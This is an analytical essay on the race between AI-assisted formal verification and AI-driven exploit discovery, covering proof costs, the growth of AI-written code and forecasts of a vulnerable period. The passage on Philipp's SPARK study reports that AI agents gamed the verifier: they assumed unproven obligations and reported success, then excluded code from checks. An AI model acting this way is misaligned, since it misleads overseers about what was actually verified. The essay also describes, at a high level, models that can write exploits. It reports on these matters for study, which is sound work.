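Counting machine instructions gives another rough estimate. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, Anthropic's 180 million lines cover about 5.4 million instructions, including many copies of the same standard library. If the Linux kernel compiled to as many instructions per line as xv6, its full source code would produce about 52 million instructions. So the largest verification project ever published covers about a tenth as much code as the Linux kernel, even counting the copies. No single computer uses all of Linux's source code, but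 an ordinary server also runs a web server, a database and hundreds of other components.

Very little of the software on that server or on a phone has a proof about the exact instructions it runs. Leip notes that most people run Anthropic's libraries on other processors, and the Signal proofs do not cover the phone apps. Even the CPython project, which works on one program, had covered only 16% of it, including 10% of the interpreter's core and 9% of the standard library.

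Replacing old software may raise the total faster than proving it correct. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly, the human-readable form of machine instructions. It includes every algorithm used by Python's `cryptography` package and runs on six kinds of processor, including those in most phones and PCs. Lean proofs show that each algorithm matches its specification and that its running time doesn't reveal secrets, which closes one of the side channels that the Signal proofs leave open.

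The developers announced the library on 28 November, so it has had almost no time to reach users. Cryptographic libraries are also easier to replace than most software, such as a company's accounting system, because an application can switch to another library that implements the same standard.

### Which side is ahead?

At the end of 2026, vulnerability discovery costs less per result than verification. A search costs perhaps a fifteenth as much as a proof, and a working exploit can also cost less than a proof. A proof may already be better value for lasting protection against memory errors in code that rarely changes. That depends on the $2,500 estimate, which I wouldn't rely on much for code that changes every week.

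Verification is probably improving faster than exploit finding. In 2025, an expert at Galois used an AI agent for a proof and thought it took longer than writing the proof by hand. By October 2026, Claude had proved 239 compiled programs safe from crashes in a few weeks. Exploit finding also improved very quickly. The cost of breaking into AISI's test network fell by 61% between two models released two months apart. But no one has published the cost of the same set of proofs across several models, so this comparison relies on judgement.

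Defenders have secured far less of the exposed software than vulnerability discovery can reach. Proofs cover a few percent of well-tested open-source entry points and almost none of the software as people run it. Patching covers much more, but maintainers can't keep up with the bugs AI has already found.

### A proper head-to-head test

A fair experiment would give two teams the same model, the same number of tokens and the same number of human hours. One team would find and patch bugs, and the other would write specifications and proofs, fixing whatever bugs got in the way. It could work like this:

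1. Researchers choose programs at random from a list such as OSS-Fuzz, including programs that look hard to prove. They count every failed attempt.
2. They plant flaws of several kinds, including some that no memory-safety proof would catch, and tell neither team how many there are.
3. Both teams work until the budget runs out. People other than the participants check the patches and specifications.
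4. An independent group attacks both versions with a different model. It gets credit for a stated harmful result, such as reading a protected file.
5. The researchers apply the program's next ten real updates. The teams get a small budget to search or re-prove each version, and the attackers try again.

None of the published trials includes the fifth step, which would replace the guesses about r in the break-even formula with measurements.

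The experiment would also need many more than seven flaws. If searching catches 60% of flaws and proving catches 90%, the researchers would need about 32 flaws for each team to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At $2,500 per program, even 100 programs would cost each team only $250,000 in tokens, so the main expense would be paying people to check specifications and exploits.

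## Does AI-written code grow faster than it can be verified?

A fair comparison of vulnerability discovery and verification would use a fixed set of programs, but AI agents add new software every day, and very little of it has been formally verified. The amount of unverified code can therefore grow even while the amount of verified code rises quickly.

### How much code is AI writing?

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's engineers still approve that code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production software in May 2026, up from single digits in early 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). Both companies sell AI coding tools, so AI probably writes a much larger share of their code than it does at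 most other companies.

Nobody has measured how much of the whole industry's code AI writes, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 professionals estimated that 42% of the code they contributed in 2025 was either generated by AI or written by a person with significant help from AI.

We also can't calculate the total amount of code from AI's share alone. If engineers write an amount H by hand and AI's share is a, the total is H / (1 − a). If engineers kept writing as much by hand, an increase in AI's share from 50% to 75% would double the total, from 2H to 4H. They probably write less, in which case the total would grow by less or not at all.

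Direct counts suggest that AI-written code is growing fast. SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation, reports that changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms rose by 220%. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, logged 34.3 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in the year to September 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) adds that GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion in September alone, more than five times as many as a year before. AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project), up from 17% in March.

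These numbers count activity in both public and private projects, and a commit can delete code or change one character. Definitions also differ a lot. For 2025, the software vendor Panto reports 986 million commits, while *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) reports about five times as many.

Public code, which attackers can read, seems to be growing more slowly. According to Panto, there were 395 million public and open-source repositories in 2025, up 19% in a year. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that contributions to public repositories from developers in other economies rose 16% in one quarter, a pace that would give 81% over a year. Neither figure measures lines of code, so any growth rate for the amount of public code is a guess.

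People can't read all the new code carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that after 718 firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. At Anthropic, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked by August. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

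### How often is it flawed?

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had seven AI models write code for 500 security-critical tasks, producing 3,500 programs. Their tool, COBALT, looked for patterns that often go wrong, then used a solver to search for a specific value that would trigger the fault. It flagged 55.8% of the programs. The solver found such a value for 1,055 programs, or 30% of the total, while the other flagged programs only matched a pattern.

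The models' rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The kind of task made a bigger difference:

| Kind of task | Share of programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Handling untrusted input | 56% |
| Authentication | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

Each kind made up a fifth of the prompts, so a different mixture would have given a different average.

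The solver's results are also weaker than "proven exploitable" suggests. A typical flagged program reserves memory for n four-byte numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, n = 2³⁰ + 1 makes the product 4n wrap round to 4, so the program reserves four bytes instead of about four billion. But most computers now calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, which gives the right answer for this n. The solver could also choose any n, whereas the rest of a real program might limit it. Blain and Noiseux did run seven selected cases, and six worked: four memory errors, a recovered password and a database query that returned private records.

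The study also tested whether models could recognise their own mistakes. Using an earlier set of 50 prompts, it asked five models for a security review of 89 of their own programs, all with flaws that a solver had proven. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Asking for secure code in the first place helped much less, reducing the share of flagged programs from 64.8% to 60.8%.

Having a model review its own code before anyone uses it looks worthwhile. However, every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The test therefore didn't measure false alarms, and in Mahon's experiments, models kept reporting bugs in correct programs.

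Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind COBALT, and they tested none of the strongest models available at the time. But other methods also give high rates of insecure code. According to *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026), the security company Veracode reported in 2025 that AI-written code passed its security checks 55% of the time. *Broken by Default* also cites a 2023 experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly more vulnerabilities than people without one, and were more confident in their code. That experiment is the most relevant of these to whether AI makes code less secure, because it had a comparison group working without AI, but the assistant it used is now very old.

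All these tests concentrate on tasks that are easy to get wrong, so they don't show that half of all AI-written programs are vulnerable. Newer models probably also write safer code. But the number of new flaws can still rise, because it also depends on how much code is written. If a company makes 3.2 times as many changes as before, flaws per change have to fall by 69% to keep the number of new flaws constant.

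### Programs written for one afternoon

Some AI-written code will never need a proof. In the April essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier describes "instant software", which an AI writes for one person or organisation and the user may delete after use. He says such programs are generally full of vulnerabilities, because AI writes insecure code and the people asking for it often don't understand security.

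Schneier nevertheless thinks instant software has some advantages for defenders. Attackers usually can't get a copy to study. If a program exists for only an afternoon, its flaws last no longer than that. And when everybody runs different code, an exploit for one program may not work on another, so an attacker can't count on using the same flaw against a million victims.

These advantages disappear if people keep the programs, and Schneier expects many to stay on networks for a long time or end up in shared libraries that attackers can download. The programs may also be less varied than they look. Blain and Noiseux found the same unguarded memory calculation in the output of all seven models. An attacker who knows which mistakes a model tends to make could guess at flaws in a program without seeing it.

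A $2,500 proof makes no sense for a program used once. A sandbox is cheaper and covers every such program, including those not yet written. Verification matters for code that stays in use and is exposed to attackers.

### A race between two growth rates

Suppose there are 100 million lines of exposed code, growing by 30% a year. Defenders verify 10 million lines in the first year and double the amount every year after that. At the end of year t, the number of unverified lines, in millions, is

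U(t) = 100 × 1.3ᵗ − 10 × (2ᵗ − 1),

until it reaches zero.

| End of year | All exposed code (millions of lines) | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 10 | 120 |
| 2 | 169 | 30 | 139 |
| 3 | 220 | 70 | 150 |
| 4 | 286 | 150 | 136 |
| 5 | 371 | 310 | 61 |
| 6 | 483 | 483 | 0 |

The amount of unverified code grows for three years, even though verification grows much faster in percentage terms. It peaks near 150 million lines and reaches zero in year six. Someone who saw only the first three years would conclude that defenders were losing.

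If the code also doubles every year, the verified share is

10 × (2ᵗ − 1) / (100 × 2ᵗ) = 10% × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ),

which never reaches 10%. Defenders would verify twice as much every year, and the unverified code would double along with it.

The starting amount matters, though less than the growth rates. If defenders verified only 1 million lines in the first year, and code again grew by 30% a year, they would finish in year eleven, or in year seventeen if they started with 100,000 lines. Ten million lines is a generous assumption for the first year, since Anthropic's proofs cover only about 5.4 million machine instructions, many of them copies of the same library. A total of 100 million lines is a low estimate of the world's exposed code, since Linux alone has 40 million.

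Nobody knows either growth rate well. Verification may have grown much more than twofold in 2026, but one year doesn't establish a trend. The calculation also treats all lines of code as equally hard to prove, but defenders will presumably verify the easy ones first.

### What happens to a proof when the code changes?

The table assumes that code stays verified, but every change to the code can break its proof. How much breaks depends on the change.

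Large proofs usually treat each function separately. The proof of a function that calls the message-copying routine relies only on the routine's specification. If a programmer rewrites the routine and it still meets that specification, only the routine's own proof needs updating. If the specification changes, the callers' proofs may break. A changed invariant can affect the whole program, as it did when the seL4 team added one small feature. Proofs about compiled programs are also harder to maintain because a small edit to the source can move many instructions to new addresses.

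Even a change that has no effect on behaviour can break a proof. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, made 458 altered versions of short Lean programs and used Lean to prove that each version always gave the same result as the original. They then rechecked the old proofs unedited. When the alteration moved some or all of a function's code into a helper function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of the proofs written by three specialised AI provers.

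The theorems were all still true. Nearly all the human-written proofs began by replacing the function's name with its definition. After the change, that definition was only a call to the helper, so the proof's next step could fail. Expanding the helper as well is a very small repair. Editing a single name fixed 51 of the 54 human-written proofs that Mandiga and Li tried to repair this way, and 58 of the 85 AI-written ones. A broken proof may therefore take only a few seconds to fix, so the number of broken proofs overstates the work of maintaining them.

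Harder repairs can often keep part of the old proof. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can keep the first n lines of a proof, replace the rest and have Rocq check the result. In one example, the agent tried to apply a fact about every position before i to a position that might be i itself. After Rocq's feedback exposed the gap, the agent kept the opening lines, split the proof into two cases and reused its original idea for the first. It proved 60% of 280 lemmas about C programs, compared with 47% for the best earlier system, at about half the cost. These proofs were new, but repairing a broken one should need the same skill.

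There are also some examples of AI maintaining existing proofs:

- *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes ACDC, which fixes bugs in a verified compiler and automatically updates the correctness proofs that the fixes affect.
- *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes repairing the proof of a garbage collector, the part of a system that reclaims unused memory. Letting programs modify existing data had made the collector's old invariant false. An AI agent helped repair the proofs, with a person supervising.
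- The author of *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* had AI agents extend a compiler proof to a stronger property and a more complex source language. They succeeded, "but not without frustration and limitations".

None of these measures the effort per release over years of ordinary updates, so we have to guess how much upkeep would slow verification. If 30% of the verified lines had to be re-proved every year, and each took as much work as a new line, the defenders in the table would still barely finish in year six, because their capacity grows so quickly. If the code doubled every year, this upkeep would lower the most they could ever verify from 10% to about 7.7%.

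Upkeep matters much more once capacity stops growing. If capacity stayed at the sixth year's 320 million lines, defenders in year eight would have about 188 million old lines to re-prove and as many new ones to prove. The total of 376 million would exceed that capacity, so unverified code would start to build up again. Without upkeep, this wouldn't happen until year eleven.

### Writing the code and the proof together

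The best way to avoid the race is to stop adding unverified code. An agent that writes a program and its proof together can choose a design that is easy to prove correct and record each loop's invariant while writing the loop. Someone proving old code correct has to work out why it was supposed to be safe.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, the verifiable subset of Ada. The software includes encryption routines, the protocols behind secure web and remote-login connections, and a messaging client. The agents, which used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, specifications and tests, then ran SPARK's verifier and used its error messages to make repairs. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

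The verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations. Of these, 5,039 belong to a human-written data structure, and the other 44,000 or so belong to the agents' code. For some basic routines, such as the AES cipher, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For most of the rest, including all the network protocols, they show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as writing outside a buffer.

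Three of the components together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model costs. For one of them, Philipp compares six hours of supervision with the roughly 240 hours a junior developer needed for a similar program and proof. That is a 40-fold saving, or about 20-fold after allowing for review and preparation. Philipp describes this single comparison as illustrative.

One bug shows what these proofs leave out. In SSH, the remote-login protocol, both computers calculate their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them:

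| | Order of the values |
|---|---|
| SSH standard | K, H, X, session ID |
| Agent's code | K, X, H, session ID |

The verifier accepted the code because no property specified the order. The opening handshake also seemed to work, since it doesn't use the derived keys. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

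This bug was fairly easy to catch because it stopped the program from working. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both could have had the same mistake and still communicated. A missing security rule can be harder to notice, because the program may work normally for everyone except an attacker. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) mentions a service, Lovable, where any user could read any other user's project. The company, which sells formal verification, argues that writing a formal model before release forces developers to state such rules. Writing a model does make them think about who may do what, but an agent that writes its own specification can leave out a rule as easily as it swapped the two values.

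The agents also cheated. When one couldn't prove some proof obligations, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification instead. Banning all exclusions wouldn't work, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded. A person still has to check what the proof covers.

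Despite these problems, writing proofs with the code would greatly increase the share of code that is verified. If all new code came with a proof, defenders would have only the original 100 million lines left to verify. At the rates in the table, and ignoring upkeep, they would finish in year four, however fast the new code grew. If only half of the new code came with a proof and the total amount of code doubled every year, the verified share would approach 60% instead of 10%.

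So far, very little new code is produced this way. Philipp's agents wrote about 76,000 lines. GitHub received about 2,800 commits a second in September, so even if commits averaged only one new line each, it would have received that much code in under half a minute.

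## How long could the vulnerable period last?

The vulnerable period starts when cheap AI exploitation becomes common and ends when the owners of exposed software have patched, verified or replaced it. Nobody has published a full forecast of its length. Most estimates cover only one part of it, either how soon attackers will get strong models or how soon proofs will become cheap.

### Has it started?

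Exploitation was already cheap in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview turned published Linux flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, in less than a day and for under $2,000. But only selected partners could use the model, so such exploitation wasn't common.

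By October, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, could write working exploits for recently patched Firefox flaws at about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also dates the start of the vulnerable period to October. He reports that people had begun calling the month "Black October" after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, and that firms that respond to break-ins were strained. He expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

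A disclosed flaw isn't necessarily used in an attack, though. In September, Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that he had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws. He thinks criminals have no reason to look for new flaws because ones that are several years old still work well enough. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues instead that autonomous attack "has arrived", citing reports from August that suspected Chinese state attackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, recommends that the US build up both AI attack and AI defence, which it could be paid to do.

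October 2026 is a reasonable start date for the capability, but it's unclear how much damage attackers are doing with it. If Sanabria is right, they may not use new flaws heavily until defenders have fixed the old ones.

The end of the vulnerable period is harder to define, because some software will always be out of date. A workable definition is the point when 95% of installed copies of a given kind of software are no longer easy to break into. By this definition, the period can end years earlier for phones than for factory controllers.

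### What forecasters expect

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defenders to win eventually. They compare language models with fuzzers, which helped attackers, as people had feared, but are now a standard way of protecting open-source software. Defenders can also search code before it ships, when attackers usually can't see it. The comparison with fuzzers is less reassuring about the transition, which the researchers call "fraught", because a skilled person still had to turn the crashes a fuzzer found into attacks, whereas Mythos Preview can both find flaws and write the attacks.

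A draft announcement that Anthropic accidentally leaked warned of models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) comes closest to estimating how long the vulnerable period could last. It says that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", while AI capabilities will probably advance a lot within months. Anthropic sells access to these models and a product that scans code for flaws, so it benefits if companies feel they need to hurry. It has less to gain from admitting that its own models help attackers.

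Government warnings have focused on when the vulnerable period will start. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June the intelligence agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said AI models specialized for cyber attacks were only months away. Security agencies have good reason to warn early, since a false alarm harms them less than a late warning. But events since then have been consistent with what they said.

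Forecasts about proofs are more optimistic. In December 2025, Kleppmann expected proof writing to become fully automated "in the next few years". He was extrapolating from models' existing ability to write proof scripts under expert guidance. He thought the next limit would be cultural, because developers would have to realise that verification had become practical.

Eleven months later, Keles judged that AI had made formal verification mainstream, citing the growing number of start-ups and the interest of leading developers of coding tools. This supports Kleppmann's forecast about automation so far, but growing interest doesn't show that formal verification is widely used.

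The strongest prediction comes from Rob McHenry of DARPA, who argued in 2025 that formal methods combined with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, quotes him but gives no date by which this might happen. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* makes the milder claim that the tools can "significantly reduce" vulnerabilities, and adds that a dramatic improvement requires broad adoption. DARPA has funded such tools for over a decade and has an interest in their success, which makes its milder claim somewhat more credible.

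Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* predicts that verification will become widespread "in years not decades" and shift the balance strongly towards defenders. Atlas promotes this approach and was seeking support for it. Like Kleppmann and McHenry, Atlas mainly forecasts when verification will become affordable, and old software could stay in use long after that.

### How long is the defenders' head start?

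Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start by letting them use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when about 150 more organisations joined, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

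That brought the total to around 200. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. It widened access again in October, with three tiers for security professionals. In the meantime, defenders outside the programme could use public models, which could already find many serious flaws.

How soon attackers could catch up depends partly on when other companies match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many of them to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, so between December 2026 and June 2027. At least one rival, OpenAI, was faster. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as the two models that made unusually large jumps in April.

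Open-weight models matter more to attackers because users can remove their safeguards. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official quoted in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026), estimates that these models lag frontier models by five to seven months, close to the four to seven months that AISI measured. A lag of four to seven months, counted from April, would mean that an open model matches Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

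That may be too early. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported in August that the newest large Chinese model was still well behind on exploits. GLM 5.3 did produce Firefox exploits, but nobody gave Mythos Preview the same test, so the two can't be compared directly on it. A head start of six months to a year fits the evidence.

Its value depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose an owner fixes 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, the share fixed is

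1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

A twelve-month head start would raise this to 72%. Fixing 20% a month for six months would raise it to 74%, so doubling the speed of repair helps about as much as doubling the head start. Companies can restrict their own models, but they can't stop a competitor from releasing one, so faster repair is the safer goal.

Open-source maintainers have been much slower than this. Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November lists 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities in 680 projects, and the company knew of patches for 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). It had known of 97 patches on 22 May, so known patches rose by a little over three a day. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 would take almost four years, even if nobody reported another flaw. The true time is probably shorter, because some patches go unannounced and AI now writes many patches. Still, most of those flaws were open when the first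 head start was running out, and each stronger model will find more.

### A model of how much code people can verify

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the Substack newsletter A Strange Attractor, has the only explicit model of how much verification a large project could manage. It takes the seL4 microkernel as a reference, with L = 10,000 lines of code and P = 20 person-years of proof work. For a program of n lines and an AI speed-up of s, the effort in person-years is

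E = P × (n/L)² ÷ s.

The square comes from two findings about past projects, mostly seL4. Proof length grew with the square of specification length, and specification length grew roughly in proportion to code length. One plausible reason is that every operation in a kernel has to preserve every invariant. If a program twice as long has twice as many operations and twice as many invariants, it has four times as many combinations to check.

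To find the largest program that a given effort can cover, solve for n:

n = L × √(sE/P).

The essay's upper limit for a major project is 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work it took to write Linux. With s = 1, the square root is √375, or about 19.4, so n is about 194,000 lines.

| AI speed-up | Largest program for 7,500 person-years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 194,000 lines |
| 10 | 612,000 lines |
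| 100 | 1.9 million lines |

Because of the square, making people ten times faster lets them verify a program only about three times as long.

By this estimate, verifying Linux would be impossible. Its 40 million lines are 4,000 times as many as seL4's, so the effort is 16 million times as large, or 320 million person-years. The earlier figure of 128 million assumed a more optimistic 8 person-years for seL4. A speed-up of 100 would still leave 3.2 million person-years. Reducing the effort to 7,500 person-years would require a speed-up of about 43,000.

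Verifying smaller programs looks difficult but possible. With a tenfold speed-up, the compression library zlib, at 55,000 lines, would take about 60 person-years, and SQLite, at 156,000 lines, would take about 490. The essay recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines.

It puts the most plausible speed-up over the next few years at 3 to 10 times, as a compromise between conflicting pieces of evidence. The best models took about 100 seconds on a mathematics competition that gives people three hours, making them roughly 100 times faster. But in studies of ordinary programming, results ranged from a 56% speed-up to a 19% slowdown.

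### How well does the model fit the 2026 proofs?

The speed-up now looks too low. The proof of the xv6 operating system is a fairly close comparison, since xv6 is a small kernel like seL4. For its 6,657 lines, the model predicts about 9 person-years of work without AI. With AI agents, the work took 102 days. The speed-up was about 32 times if one person supervised the agents full time, and about 11 times if three people did.

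AI-driven proof has advanced further in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, while a community project had been working towards one since 2024. That is more than 50 times faster in calendar time, although many contributors to such projects work part-time and want to build a reusable library. In blockchain software, Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* estimates that a Rocq proof that took four person-weeks in July 2025 would now take less than one. The estimate is a guess, since nobody has repeated the work, but the proof is the kind of practical task the essay discusses.

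Anthropic's October proofs suggest an even larger speed-up. According to OpenNET, a typical program in the project had about 18,000 machine instructions. At xv6's ratio of instructions to lines of code, this is roughly 14,000 lines, which would take 38 person-years to prove under the model. Proving all 239 programs separately would take about 9,000 person-years. Anthropic lists 15 authors for work that took weeks. Even if 100 people had spent a year on it, the speed-up would be about 90-fold.

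That number overstates AI's performance because the programs share much of their code, and a proof that a program never crashes is much weaker than the proof that the seL4 kernel does exactly what its specification requires. But the weaker property would still rule out most memory-safety attacks, so it may be the better one to estimate for security.

The choice of a single reference project affects the model's result even more than the speed-up does. The essay uses seL4 rather than the verified compiler CompCert because seL4 gives a more cautious answer. It counts 46,000 lines and 6 person-years for CompCert. With those numbers, the same formula gives 1.6 million lines for 7,500 person-years without AI, more than eight times the figure based on seL4.

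The quadratic growth is the biggest uncertainty. It applies to a program that someone verifies as a single unit. If a team can split the program into m equal parts and prove each separately, the total becomes

m × P × (n/(mL))² ÷ s = P × (n/L)² ÷ (ms),

which is m times smaller. Splitting Linux into 4,000 parts the size of seL4 would reduce 320 million person-years to 80,000. With a speed-up of 10 it would take 8,000, close to the essay's limit, and with a speed-up of 100 it would take 800.

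This leaves out the work of proving that the parts fit together, and parts of Linux share a lot of data. With a speed-up of 100, the true figure could be anywhere from 800 to 3.2 million person-years. Nothing published in October or November narrows this range much, because the libraries were already separate programs and the November work on CPython proceeds one function at a time. To measure how the work grows with program size, researchers would have to use one model to prove the same property of programs of 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 lines, and nobody has published such a test.

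The formula is also based on seL4, the first project of its kind, and has no separate term for one-time work. Nearly half the work on seL4 went into reusable tools and libraries, so the formula overstates the effort for later projects.

The essay's advice to begin with small, widely used libraries has held up well, since that is what Anthropic did.

### Why verified software can go unused

Proving a program correct doesn't ensure that people will install it. The verified library miTLS lost out to OpenSSL partly because applications call different functions in each, so a company that wanted to switch would have had to rewrite its applications. Smaller pieces of verified code did better. Firefox adopted parts of HACL*, the cryptographic library used in miTLS, although the style of the machine-generated code was an obstacle.

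Performance is another obstacle. Programs compiled with CompCert can run more slowly because other compilers use aggressive optimisations that nobody has verified for CompCert. Verification doesn't have to make software slower, though. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that proofs gave them the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky.

AI could remove much of this friction by adapting a verified library to the functions that applications expect, or by proving faster code correct. Proofs about existing source code avoid the problem because users keep the same library, with its speed and functions unchanged. The October proofs could therefore be adopted more easily than miTLS was, once somebody extends them to the processors and standard libraries that people use.

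Other delays have little to do with proofs. Operators of critical infrastructure are often reluctant to install even urgent patches. Much government and financial software is in COBOL, an old language with many incompatible versions. Researchers who tried to define it formally in the 1990s covered only about 40% of it. Funding can also cause delays, because a verified database helps all its users but its maintainers bear the cost. Each user therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

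Attackers don't have these problems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays the point that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

Slow updating prolongs the vulnerable period. If half of the machines still running the old version switch to the new one in every period of length h, 95% will have switched after h × log₂ 20, or about 4.3h.

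| Time for half the remaining machines to switch | Time until 95% have switched |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 month |
| 6 months | 2.2 years |
| 3 years | 13 years |

These are illustrative values for a browser that updates itself, a company's servers and industrial equipment. Even if someone published a perfect proof tomorrow, some users of equipment that people replace only when it wears out would remain exposed into the 2040s. Carlini and colleagues mention a worse case, in which a company still depends on an application that it acquired and no longer supports. Nobody will write the new version, so there is no limit on how long the application could stay vulnerable.

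### Short, middle and long scenarios

The vulnerable period lasts roughly the time until a good fix exists plus the time it then takes to reach 95% of users. Starting from October 2026, three sets of assumptions give very different end dates.

| Scenario | Time until fixes exist | Time until 95% have them | End of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1.5 years | 1 month | Late 2027 to mid-2028 |
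| Middle | 2 to 4 years | 2.2 years | Late 2030 to late 2032 |
| Long | 2 to 4 years | 13 years | Early 2040s |

The short scenario suits phones, browsers and large cloud services, whose owners have big security teams and can update nearly every machine within weeks. It assumes that these teams patch or formally verify their most exposed code by early 2028, and that they get each new closed model several months before an equally capable open one appears. It also assumes that stronger models stop finding many new flaws. The evidence for this is weak so far, since Firefox still needed 167 security fixes in one October release. Proofs of memory safety would make this assumption much more likely to hold.

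Ordinary company and government networks fit the middle scenario better. It assumes that proofs keep getting easier to produce, that large programs can be split into parts without too much extra work, and that most new code comes with proofs or at least runs behind a secure boundary. In it, developers verify or replace the most widely used libraries and kernels between 2028 and 2030, and administrators then take a couple of years to install them. This is the best single guess for a typical organisation, but the vulnerable period could easily end several years earlier or later because so little is known about the quadratic growth.

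The long scenario could occur even if developers produce good replacements as quickly as in the middle scenario, because factory controllers, medical devices and cheap connected gadgets that nobody updates would remain vulnerable. For software in general, the period could last indefinitely if people keep adding unverified code as fast as others verify existing code.

Owners of old equipment can shorten the vulnerable period without replacing the equipment. They can disconnect a device that doesn't need the internet, or put a small verified gateway in front of one that does, so that only well-formed commands from approved senders reach it. They could install such a gateway within months, even if the device behind it stays in use for another ten years.
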